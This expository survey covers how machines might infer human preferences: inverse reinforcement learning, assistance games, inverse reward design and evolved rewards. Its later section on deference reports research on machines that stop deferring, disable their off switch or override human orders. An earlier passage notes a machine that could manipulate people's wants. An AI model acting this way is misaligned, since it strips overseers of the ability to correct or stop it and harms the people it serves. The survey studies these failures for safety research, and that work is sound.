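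| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for moving at Home, −1 for staying in the Shop | Goes Home and stays there |
| Sensible, negated | Seeks the lowest return | −1 for staying in the Shop | Never stays in the Shop |

All five explanations predict the same behaviour. The greedy explanation rewards the person for whatever she does, so a machine that adopts it merely imitates her, including her mistakes. A machine that adopts the anti-greedy explanation has a regret of 9 if it starts at Home and 10 if it starts in the Shop, the worst result possible in this world.

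The three degenerate explanations are among the shortest explanations of any behaviour. Applying a planner to a reward produces the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. Each degenerate explanation adds only a few symbols to that description. The indifferent one adds a zero. The greedy one adds a rule that gives a reward of 1 for whatever action the policy takes, and a search for the action with the largest reward. The anti-greedy one is the greedy one with two minus signs added.

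Two minus signs also turn the sensible explanation into its negative. The program flips the sign of the reward, and the planner flips the sign of whatever reward it receives before planning. The resulting explanation describes a person who hates the Shop and completely fails to avoid it. The minus signs cancel as long as the planner and reward stay together, but a machine meant to improve on human performance discards the planner and keeps the flipped reward.

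These results depend on the programming language. One can design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible explanation and every other explanation takes a very long program. The shortest programs for the same explanation in any two languages differ in length by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as one likes. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations like negation, attaching a zero and searching for a maximum are short, as they are in ordinary programming languages. The sensible explanation might still be a few symbols shorter than its negative in one ordinary language, but another could reverse the order.

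Other measures of simplicity do not solve the problem either. If running time counts as well as length, the indifferent explanation is still about as simple as the policy. Penalising only complicated rewards favours the indifferent explanation, whose reward is zero, and penalising only complicated planners favours the greedy one. Requiring the planner and reward to be equally complicated excludes all three, but it allows hybrids that are indifferent in some situations and greedy in others.

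The remaining step, which is the weakest, is Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that the sensible explanation of real human behaviour is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to include the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to cover why this effect, called anchoring, seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, both across and within cultures, and the same person may change their mind.

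This shows that the sensible explanation is long, but human behaviour is complicated too, and its shortest description may still involve aims and biases. A physicist could likewise write the whole history of the universe into the initial conditions and use laws that do nothing, and few people think this discredits simplicity in physics. Armstrong and Mindermann label this part of their argument a conjecture, which seems right. The comparison with physics is limited, however, because physicists can test rival laws by experiment, whereas two explanations that produce the same complete policy predict the same result for every experiment on the person. The negated explanation is also a problem however short the sensible one is.

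The ambiguity matters more once a machine can influence people. A person's complete policy includes what they would do after manipulative advertising, drugs or brain surgery. Their changed behaviour could be the rational pursuit of new wants, or the result of the machine overriding their old ones. If the machine assigns even a small probability to the first reading, it may get a higher expected reward by changing people so that they want things that are easy to provide.

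### Hume's gap and normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann see their result as an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions. Behaviour is the "is", and the reward function, which tells the machine what to bring about, is the "ought". The parallel is a little loose, since most people would regard what someone wants as a fact about that person. But the gap in the reasoning is the same, and it shows up in the formula for Bayesian inference:

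P(π | R) = sum over all planners *p* of P(π | R, *p*) × P(*p*)

The observer has to supply P(*p*), the probability of each planner, before any behaviour can count as evidence. Bayesian IRL assigns probability 1 to the Boltzmann-rational planner, which is why trips to the Shop soon favoured the Shop reward. If an observer instead gives equal probability to that planner and its negative, every trip is as likely under the Shop reward as under the opposite reward, so no number of trips can distinguish the two rewards.

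Inferring what a person wants from their behaviour requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot provide them. Boltzmann-rationality is one such assumption. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) gives smaller examples, such as "people are at least weakly rational" or a label marking one particular case of anchoring as a bias.

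An assumption about how a person acts can be true but too weak to reveal their whole reward function. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a demonstrator who is still learning the task and assumes only that their regret becomes negligible over time. In general, an observer can then learn which action the demonstrator prefers in each state, but not how the other actions compare. Assuming that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational gives guarantees about the whole reward function, but it also assumes that they estimate the value of every action perfectly, which is unrealistic for a person with limited time and attention.

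### How people read one another

People guess what others want all the time. The others often confirm the guesses, and the guesses help predict what they will do next. This looks like the inference that Armstrong and Mindermann proved impossible, and Armstrong says in *Is my result wrong?* (2019) that he too found the result counter-intuitive at first. He explains that evolution gave people similar mental machinery for empathy. Two observers who watch a third person therefore reach similar conclusions, and the third person agrees because they use the same machinery on their own thoughts. The observers share normative assumptions without noticing that they are assumptions.

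This reply does not refute the theorem, but it makes it much less worrying. If nearly everyone shares the assumptions, perhaps engineers can build them in, as they already do informally. Someone who trains a program to detect clickbait, for example, collects headlines that people click on but do not really want to read, and so builds their own judgement of other people's mistakes into the system. Armstrong does not object to this, but he expects such judgements to fail in unusual situations. They also differ somewhat between cultures: Americans tend to explain an action by the person's character, while Indians give more weight to the circumstances.

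It is still an open question how much people must build into the program. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of preferences, beliefs and biases are enough for a program to interpret everything else people have written on the subject, from psychology papers to novels. In the pessimistic scenario, the three are too entangled for this to work. Anchoring, he argues, is formally very close to a taste and quite unlike hindsight bias, so a handful of examples would not teach the program to tell biases from preferences. Psychology papers would then be only more behaviour for it to predict. In Armstrong's follow-up plan, the subject of the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), people build in the assumptions and definitions, and the AI does most of the inferring.

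Sammy Martin suggested in a comment on Armstrong's essay that comparing what people do with what they approve of might reduce the number of assumptions needed to infer their preferences. Someone may eat cake but approve of eating salad. If the same preference underlies both, the difference must come from bias. This comparison seems useful, but an observer still has to decide whether the action or the approval is closer to what the person wants, since people sometimes approve of things mainly because they sound good.

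### Learning biases from tasks with known goals

Another way to supply the assumptions is to watch people in tasks whose goals are already known, learn how they plan, and apply the result elsewhere. If the person who never leaves Home is paid for every step in the Shop and still doesn't go, she evidently fails to plan ahead, provided that she wants the money. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Shah for a podcast, mentioned a more exact version from economics, in which people are paid in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so they are worth exactly twice as much as one, which is not true of doubling a sum of money.

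Shah and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people in mazes of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards. Some chose optimally, some saw only nearby rewards, and some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would lead. Others discounted the future hyperbolically, like someone who would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, but takes the $100 once day 30 arrives. Each type also had a noisy version that made random mistakes in the Boltzmann-rational way.

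A neural network served as the planner. In one version, it learned from 7,000 policies with known rewards, and the program then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. The other version had no known rewards. It started with a network trained to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and rewards together to fit the behaviour. Both versions assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people may have special habits for particular tasks.

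The table shows how much true reward a machine obtains by maximising the inferred reward, as a percentage of the best possible. The last column uses an exact planning calculation in place of the network and assumes nearly optimal choices.

| Simulated person | Network assumes optimal choices | Network assumes Boltzmann-rational choices | Planner learned, some rewards known | Planner learned, no rewards known | Exact planner |
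|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Hyperbolic, unaware of it | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| The same, with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Average of all 12 types | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one, but Shah and colleagues were disappointed because the network was only an approximate planner and the exact calculation did much better on optimal people. Their verdict seems slightly too harsh, given how the exact planner did on other kinds of people. It does best when the person makes no random errors, even if the person is biased, but it does very badly on several of the types who make random errors, and its average is well below that of either learned planner.

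The version that had neither known rewards nor the optimal starting point inferred rewards that earned 2.6 percent of the maximum, about what a random reward would earn. Yet it predicted an optimal person's moves in rearranged mazes better than any other version, with 72 percent correct against 64 percent for the version that started from an optimal agent. The exact planner inferred the best rewards but predicted only 26 percent of moves correctly. These percentages are hard to interpret because several moves are often equally good, but the results show the gap Christiano described between predicting what people do and identifying their aims. The 2.6 percent figure was also identical for all twelve types of people, which suggests that the network had explained all the behaviour through the planner and barely changed the reward, much like the indifferent explanation.

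*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) removes the bottleneck of the approximate planner by not modelling the planner at all. Instead, a network is trained on examples of behaviour with known rewards to map behaviour directly to reward. On the maze benchmark, this method came close to the maximum for every type of person and matched or beat the method of Shah and colleagues in every condition. It was also tested in a simulation where a robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrator only gestured towards the goal. Policies trained on the inferred rewards covered 82 percent of the distance to the goal, compared with 90 percent for policies trained on the true reward. Standard imitation methods made no progress.

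In a simpler reaching task, some demonstrators reached for a point on the opposite side from the goal. Their behaviour was close to that of the perfectly anti-rational person, but the method coped well because the labelled examples showed whether demonstrators were pursuing the reward or avoiding it. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data the method does as well as the available behaviour permits. The proof assumes that people behave the same way in training and in use, and the experiments took their labels, 10,000 per task for 1,280 tasks in the main runs, from a simulator in which the true rewards were known. Nobody has such labels for designing a city. Known goals therefore widen the narrow domains where Christiano expected inference to work, but they don't yet make it work outside narrow domains.

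Knowing a person's bias does not always make the reward recoverable, either. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that the behaviour of people who discount hyperbolically, among others, does not contain enough information to identify the best policy for them. Other biases are informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), a rational person walks away from a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards beyond it is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals their preference to anyone who knows they are an optimist.

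Shah later came to accept simpler models. He told Filan that a behavioural model mainly has to give every action a decent probability and better actions a higher one, and that Boltzmann-rationality is a reasonable way to do this. Using Boltzmann-rationality still means interpreting systematic mistakes as preferences.

### Introspection and brain data

Christiano's table and Armstrong and Mindermann's policy describe only what people do. People's explanations of why they do it are also behaviour, and an observer needs some reason to believe them. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, cites research showing that people may have no direct access to what shaped their judgements, and that when an experimenter secretly swaps what they chose for something else, they still give convincing reasons for choosing it. An observer can therefore learn from people's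 explanations only by making assumptions about how people produce them.

Wang mainly questions the use of language models to explain human decisions. These models can predict choices well and give fluent, psychologically informed reasons for them. A system that first predicts the choice and then makes up a plausible story would do just as well, so Wang asks for tests that could tell the difference. If the claim is that a person is sensitive to losses, for example, researchers should change what counts as a loss and see whether the choice changes as the explanation implies. Such tests can expose many false explanations, but they cannot separate the sensible explanation from its negative, because both predict the same choice in every situation.

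Brain data could in principle show what a person wants better than behaviour alone. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) discusses inferring the brain's reward functions, using the well-studied link between its reward systems and reinforcement learning. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes training reward functions to predict brain signals alongside people's explicit ratings, in the hope of making the functions more robust. Both ideas are proposals, and neither paper shows that a reward function obtained this way would be closer to what people want.

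Armstrong and Mindermann use a game of poker to explain what such evidence could add. Alice calls with a full house that only one unlikely hand can beat, although her opponent Bob is playing very confidently. She may want the money and expect to win because her cards are strong, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because he seems confident. Her call fits both of these opposite aims. Someone who could read her decision procedure would see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when those chances are good or bad. This only works if the parts of the procedure have reliable labels, such as "estimated chance of winning". The parts of a brain have no labels, and neuroscientists who want to label a signal as wanting or expecting have to begin with people whose wants they think they already know.

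## The view that a machine should learn the goal from people while staying unsure of it

If behaviour alone cannot show what a person wants, a machine that infers one reward function and treats it as certain will sometimes have the wrong one. Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and their colleagues at Berkeley therefore want the machine to stay unsure. They give it the fixed aim of serving the person's reward function, without telling it what that function is. The machine then treats everything the person does as evidence about that function, including giving an order, making a correction or reaching for the off switch. Researchers call these problems assistance games.

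In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues gave two reasons why ordinary IRL falls short. First, it recovers the reward from the person's point of view, so a robot that adopts this reward after watching someone's morning routine will try to get coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell told Filan in 2021 that the robot should have the coffee ready while the person is still washing their face. Second, IRL assumes that people behave as though nobody were watching. Someone who knows that a robot is learning from them might explain the steps, show it where the spare coffee is and let it try. Ordinary IRL does not account for such teaching, and watching someone brew a cup as efficiently as possible is a poor way for the robot to learn.

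### One reward, two players

In cooperative IRL, a human and a robot act in the same environment. The reward is R(*s*, *a*, *b*; θ), where *s* is the state, *a* is the human's action, *b* is the robot's action and θ stands for what the human cares about. Only the human knows θ, and the robot starts with a probability for each possible value. At each step, both see the state, act, see what the other did and receive the same reward. The rules don't require the human to teach or the robot to learn, but both can get more reward if they do.

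Finding the best pair of policies for two players who know different things is usually extremely hard, and the computation can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. Cooperative IRL is easier because the human's only private information is θ, which never changes. The proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players can see. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that names one action for every possible θ. The human, who knows the true θ, takes the action that the rule names for it. Since the coordinator makes all the decisions, this is a single-agent problem with θ as a hidden part of the state. It is therefore a partially observable Markov decision process, which researchers already have methods for solving.

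The reduction also shows that the robot needs to remember only the current state and its belief, meaning its present probability for each θ. After the demonstrator's first trip in the world of Home and Shop, for example, a robot that keeps its new probabilities for the three candidate rewards can forget the trip itself. The coordinator, however, is only a mathematical device. It requires that both players can agree on their policies in advance, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program a real person to follow a given policy.

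### Why a teacher acts differently from an expert

In an example of teaching from "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Behaving like an expert is not the human's best response even to a robot that expects an expert. Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she likes staples slightly better. If she acts as an expert who ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes only that θ is below 0.5, acts on the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1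 on the robot's. She does better by making one of each whenever θ lies between about 0.446 and 0.554, whereas an expert does so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then compared the two kinds of demonstration on a grid where some areas were more rewarding than others. A simulated human steered the robot for the first half of the game, and the robot inferred the reward with maximum-entropy IRL. The robot then had to act alone from a random starting point. The expert went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, which taught the robot where that spot was and little else. The teacher chose the path that maximised

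reward of the path − η × (mismatch in features)²

The mismatch is the distance between the path's feature counts and those the robot would expect from someone with the true reward. The parameter η sets how much reward the teacher will give up for clarity. In the example shown, the teacher visited both rewarding areas.

The experiment tested both demonstrators on 500 random rewards with three features and another 500 with ten. In every comparison, the robot had less regret and inferred the reward more accurately with the teacher, by margins far larger than chance would explain. Both the teacher and the robot were programs, however, and the teacher was designed with knowledge of the robot's learning algorithm. The experiment shows how much teaching can help when it is tailored to the learner, but real people may not teach this way. In a follow-up, regret was lowest when the robot assumed that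 the human's behaviour was moderately noisy. When it assumed random behaviour it learned nothing, and when it assumed perfect behaviour, too many rewards predicted the same path for it to tell them apart.

### A written reward as evidence

Designers also communicate what they want by writing reward functions. In inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues interpret a written reward in the light of the environment that its designer had in mind. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour there:

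P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × T)

T is the average true return a robot would earn by pursuing the written reward in the training environment. β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. As in Bayesian IRL, the robot combines this likelihood with its prior to get a probability for each possible true reward.

The formula is hard to use because it gives only relative probabilities. To turn them into actual ones, the robot has to compare the written reward with every other reward the designer could have written, and work out the behaviour each would produce. One approximation is to use a random sample of alternatives. Another is to work out how a robot would behave in the training environment under the written reward, treat this behaviour as if a person had demonstrated it β times, and run maximum-entropy IRL on those demonstrations.

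Suppose a designer tests a robot in the world of Home and Shop and writes the usual reward of 1 for staying in the Shop. Later, the only road runs through a Park, where each step might give a reward of −20, 0 or 20. Since the designer never tested the robot in a Park, the written reward fits all three possibilities equally well, and they remain as likely as before. If they are equally likely, their average is 0, and a robot that maximises the average walks through the Park, as if it had taken the written reward literally. Uncertainty changes the robot's behaviour only if the robot is also cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it plan for the worst reward in a sample of likely ones. In the worst case, the trip from Home is worth 0.9 × (−20 + 9) = −9.9, so the robot stays at Home.

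In their own test, the training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, with a target to reach, and the written reward favoured reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. In the test maps, 5 percent of the squares were lava. The cautious robot entered the lava much less often than one that took the written reward literally. It also headed for a target that both of its sensors identified when their readings, which had always matched in training, differed for lava, with one indicating grass and the other the target.

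Those robots had a ready-made lava detector, which is unrealistic for terrain that nobody foresaw. In a harder version, the robot got only 50 noisy readings from each square. The method worked about as well when the designer had fitted the written reward directly to such readings. It did considerably worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

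Planning for the worst also makes a robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good. The robot that avoids the Park because it might bring −20 would also avoid it if it actually brought 20, and the lava robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will have to ask its designer follow-up questions. The method also needs its candidate rewards to include one close to the true reward.

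### Reading preferences from a room

People reveal preferences even when they neither demonstrate a task nor write a reward. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves by the time a robot arrives. If a robot sent to a door finds an intact vase in its way, it can infer that people have been taking care not to break the vase.

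The robot has not seen what anyone did, so it considers every past that could have led to the present:

P(present state | reward) = sum of P(past | reward) over all pasts that end in this state

A Boltzmann-rational model of the person gives the probability of each past. Suppose a person who did not mind breaking the vase would walk through it on half of her trips. After five trips, it would be intact only about 3 percent of the time. If she did mind, it would almost certainly be intact, so finding it whole is strong evidence that she minds. To find the most likely reward, the program simulates possible pasts and calculates how to change the reward to make each one more likely. It averages these changes, giving more weight to pasts that better explain the present state, and then combines the inferred reward with the one the designer specified.

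Shah and colleagues tried this in five small grid worlds.

| What the robot finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| An intact vase between it and the door | Walks round the vase |
| A toy train running on a track, and a vase | Avoids both, but walks across the carpet |
| Two apples in a basket, and no instructions | Harvests more apples |
| A running train, and one battery where there were two | Puts the last battery in the train |
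| An intact vase far from the person's usual route | Breaks the vase on its way to the door |

A simpler way to prevent damage is to penalise the robot for changing anything. A robot trained this way protected both vases, but it did not pick apples, and it broke the train at once so that the train would stay in one place. Another method penalises only changes that make some states unreachable. A robot trained with this method protected the train but was still penalised for using up a battery, so it did not keep the train running unless the specified reward included that task.

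The same calculation explains the broken vase in the last row. The person had no reason to go near that vase, so it would have been intact whether or not she cared about it. If the robot did not know where she had started, it would also consider routes through the vase. The method needs a model of how the environment works to separate what people arranged from what would have happened anyway. The researchers supplied this model and chose the features by hand, and the worlds were small enough to list every state.

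### When the robot expects a lesson

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) shows how a robot can go wrong by interpreting people's behaviour as teaching, even though this seems sensible if people do teach. Suppose a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement and thinks it equally likely that walking on the grass is allowed or forbidden. A person who is simply walking takes the pavement half the time if grass is allowed, and always if it is forbidden. When the robot sees her take the pavement, the probability that grass is allowed therefore falls to one third. But a teacher would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed, so a robot that expects a teacher concludes that grass is forbidden. If she was not teaching, the robot is certain of this when the evidence supports a probability of only two thirds.

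The opposite mistake, taking a teacher for someone who is just doing the task, costs no more and may cost less. Milli and Dragan prove this for any game in which human and robot share a payoff. Call a robot literal if it assumes that the human is simply performing the task. The payoffs rank as follows:

1. A teacher with a robot that expects a teacher
2. A teacher with a literal robot
3. A performer with a literal robot
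4. A performer with a robot that expects a teacher

Each robot makes the best response to the kind of human it expects. A teacher so does at least as well with the robot that expects a teacher as with the literal robot, which expects a performer, and a performer does at least as well with the literal robot as with the other one. With the literal robot, a teacher by definition does at least as well as a performer. From best to worst, with ties possible, the pairings are therefore teacher with the robot that expects a teacher, teacher with the literal robot, performer with the literal robot, and performer with the robot that expects a teacher.

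Milli and Dragan then used demonstrations from 60 people whom earlier researchers had recruited online. Each person moved across a grid to a goal worth 10 points, over tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or deducted 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some people earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would see their demonstration and also received the learner's points as a bonus. As the theorem implies, a robot that assumed people were teaching did significantly worse with people who were not than a robot that took demonstrations literally did with people who were. More surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly better than the other robot even with people who were trying to teach, though this difference could be due to chance.

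Part of the explanation is that people differ, since the teaching model was the better fit for only 70 percent of those asked to teach. In simulations with this mixture, accuracy fell to 90 percent for the robot that expected people to teach, which is too small a drop to explain its poor results with real people. A more accurate model of the mixture did not help. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can be better at predicting behaviour but worse for inferring the reward, which is a concrete case of Christiano's warning about predictive accuracy.

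They suggest keeping the robot literal and making it easier to teach. This fits the 2016 grid experiment, where the robot ran ordinary IRL and still benefited from a human who taught. The objection therefore applies much more to robots that rely on being taught than to the idea that people should teach them.

### Deference and confidence

This view is attractive mainly because a machine that is unsure of its goal has a reason to let people stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off. If the human always decides correctly, proposing the action is never worse than the other two options, and it is better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would be good or bad for the human.

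Suppose the action is worth 10 if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and switching off is worth 0. The table gives the robot's own estimate of the value of each choice.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Ask a human who never errs | Ask a human who errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The robot stops asking the fallible human once its confidence passes 90 percent. This is sometimes right, as a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. But the robot also stops asking when its confidence is mistaken.

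Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) recounts a dispute over this view between Russell's group and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation. MIRI objects that an uncertain machine would do better to learn what it can by observing people, after which it has no more reason to defer. Little is lost if it has learned the right reward, although the person may still know something about the world that it does not, but nobody can correct it if it has learned the wrong one. Lasting uncertainty would not necessarily help, because a machine that can already predict the person's decision learns nothing by asking. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that a machine that can get the same information elsewhere may prefer to disable its off switch, learn and only then decide.

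Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a case where the error is in the code. A machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows the risky action's true value and can give orders. In one machine out of ten, a programmer has mistakenly reversed a sign, so the machine computes a value of 54 when the true value is −50. It then takes the risky action whatever the human orders. This happens 5 percent of the time and causes an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the highest possible payoff of 2. An off switch does not help if the machine decides whether to obey it.

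Hard-wiring the machine to obey the switch raises the human's average to 0.9, unless the machine can avoid the situations where the switch works. Carey argues more broadly that people need an off switch for when everything else has failed. A guarantee that requires the machine's prior and its whole set of candidate rewards to be right is least reliable then. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a cooperative IRL agent shuts down properly under certain conditions, but these are also demanding. For example, the human must never request an unnecessary shutdown, and the machine must know what the human has observed.

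Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already examined this trade-off in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). They prove that when people sometimes give bad orders, a robot with a correct model serves them better by occasionally disobeying. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person. In their simulations, a robot whose model left out something people cared about obeyed too little, while one with irrelevant extra features obeyed more. They therefore recommend richer models and a test for missing features. A robot that picks the reward under which the orders are most probable should obey almost any first order, so if it would override that order, its model is probably missing a feature.

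These measures make overconfidence less likely, but they do not cover Carey's reversed sign, where the machine has the right features but misreads their value. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games are primarily a tool for analysis, and that building current systems as solutions to them would not meaningfully reduce the risk of catastrophe. He thought current inference methods could not track the uncertainty that a dangerously capable machine would need.

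### The cost of solving the games

The coordinator makes cooperative IRL simpler, but the number of possible rules for the human grows exponentially with the number of candidate rewards. With two actions, there are eight rules for three candidates and more than a million for twenty. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human knows everything relevant. The method also works for humans who do not choose perfectly, but experiments rarely went beyond about ten possible goals.

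*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) went much further, with an assistant that helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10^400. A standard reinforcement learning method failed because almost any block placed without knowing the plan was wrong, so the assistant learned to do nothing. AssistanceZero instead uses one part of a neural network to predict the plan and another to predict the person's next moves. A search like the one in the Go program AlphaZero then uses both predictions to choose an action.

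With a simulated person, AssistanceZero built 26 percent of the house and reduced the person's own block placements and removals from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper reduced them only to 241. In a study, 16 participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. When someone broke a wrongly placed block, AssistanceZero often removed the similar ones. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test AssistanceZero against reward models trained on human comparisons, which are hard to apply to single moves in Minecraft.

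Much of this success depended on the simulated person. Models of the person that pursued the reward almost optimally built much faster than real people, predicted people's moves badly and produced the worst assistants. The best models combined planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 sessions. The simulated person's policy was fixed during training, so the assistant learned to help someone who did not adapt to it. In the original game, by contrast, the human and the robot adapt to each other.

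In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a repeated game in which both the human and the assistant learn. In each round, the human sees what she currently wants and acts, the assistant sees only her action and responds, and both receive the same reward. With ten possible wants and ten actions for each player, there are 10^20 pairs of policies. Their algorithms still run in a reasonable time and, in the long run, earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a class of very hard problems has fast randomised solutions, which few computer scientists expect.

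Convergence is slow. Halving the average shortfall from that 63 percent takes roughly sixteen times as many rounds, or four times as many if the human and the assistant agree on a code beforehand. The guarantee also requires the human to run a demanding algorithm of her own, and the assistant to see the reward after every round. Outside a game, someone would have to report or measure that reward.

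## The view that rewards should arise from the environment

A machine that infers its reward from people, or learns it together with them, needs people who already have goals. The most basic of those goals came from natural selection. Animals that enjoyed food and disliked injury left more offspring than others, so these likes and dislikes spread. An artificial reward could likewise come from a search over many candidates, from births and deaths in a simulated population, or from the measured consequences of an agent's actions. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, adds that inverse reinforcement learning cannot supply a reward for a situation nobody has acted in yet, and a changing world keeps producing such situations.

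### Reward as the relief of a need

The psychologist Clark Hull thought that bodily deficits such as hunger and thirst lie behind all behaviour, and that animals learn to repeat whatever reduces a deficit. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin turned this idea into a reward function in 2014. They describe the body by a list of levels, such as blood sugar and temperature. Each level h has an ideal value h*, and the drive D measures how far the whole body is from its ideal:

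D = (sum over all levels of |h* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

reward = D before the action − D after it

The constants n and m determine how quickly the drive grows with distance. Suppose n is 4, m is 2, and there is one level, with an ideal of 10 and a current value of 4. The drive is then the squared distance, 36. A meal that raises the level by 3 reduces the drive to 9 and earns a reward of 27. A second meal earns 9, and a third overshoots and earns −9. The same food can be good or bad depending on the state of the body, so nobody has to write a separate rule for when to stop eating.

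Adding up these rewards over time, with discount factor γ, gives

total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the later drives. The agent cannot change D₀, so it collects the most reward by keeping its body close to the ideal from then on. This only works if γ is below 1. Without discounting, the total would depend only on where the body starts and ends, and an agent would gain nothing by relieving its hunger sooner.

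Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that Hull's theory does not explain everything animals find rewarding. Hungry rats sometimes explore unfamiliar places instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to do so. Monkeys press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Hull's followers could not easily explain this by saying that the animals had learned to associate exploring with food, because children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned this, and exploring stays attractive without any further association with food. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution made exploration rewarding in its own right because it helped animals to survive and reproduce.

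### The best reward for a limited learner

This raises the question of which rewards evolution should build in. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat it as an optimisation problem. A fitness function F scores an agent's whole life, for example by counting its offspring. In engineering, F is the designer's objective. The agent never learns from F directly. It learns from a reward function r, and the best one is

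r* = arg max over r of E[F(h)]

Here h is the full history of one lifetime, in which a given agent learns from r in an environment drawn at random from some range. E[F(h)] is the average fitness over such lifetimes, and "arg max" selects the r that makes this average largest. This search for r contains a second search, because during each lifetime the agent looks for a policy that earns a lot of r.

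The candidate rewards include a direct translation of fitness into reward, such as 1 for each child, so the best candidate can't do worse than that. It can do better, and which reward is best depends on the agent as well as on the objective. In the world of Home and Shop, let F be the true reward, and suppose the agent never looks beyond the next reward. If it learns from the true reward, it stays stuck at Home. With a bonus of 3 for arriving in the Shop, it goes there at once and then stays, because staying earns 1 and leaving earns nothing. Its true return from Home is 9, the highest possible. The same bonus makes a far-sighted agent shuttle between the two places, for a true return of zero.

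Singh and colleagues tested the framework in small simulated worlds. In one, food and water lay in two corners of a 36-square grid. Fitness counted only the steps on which the agent was not hungry, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning one number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, although water contributed nothing to fitness directly. Performance peaked at a thirst penalty of 0.04, and with some larger penalties the agents drank enough but seldom ate.

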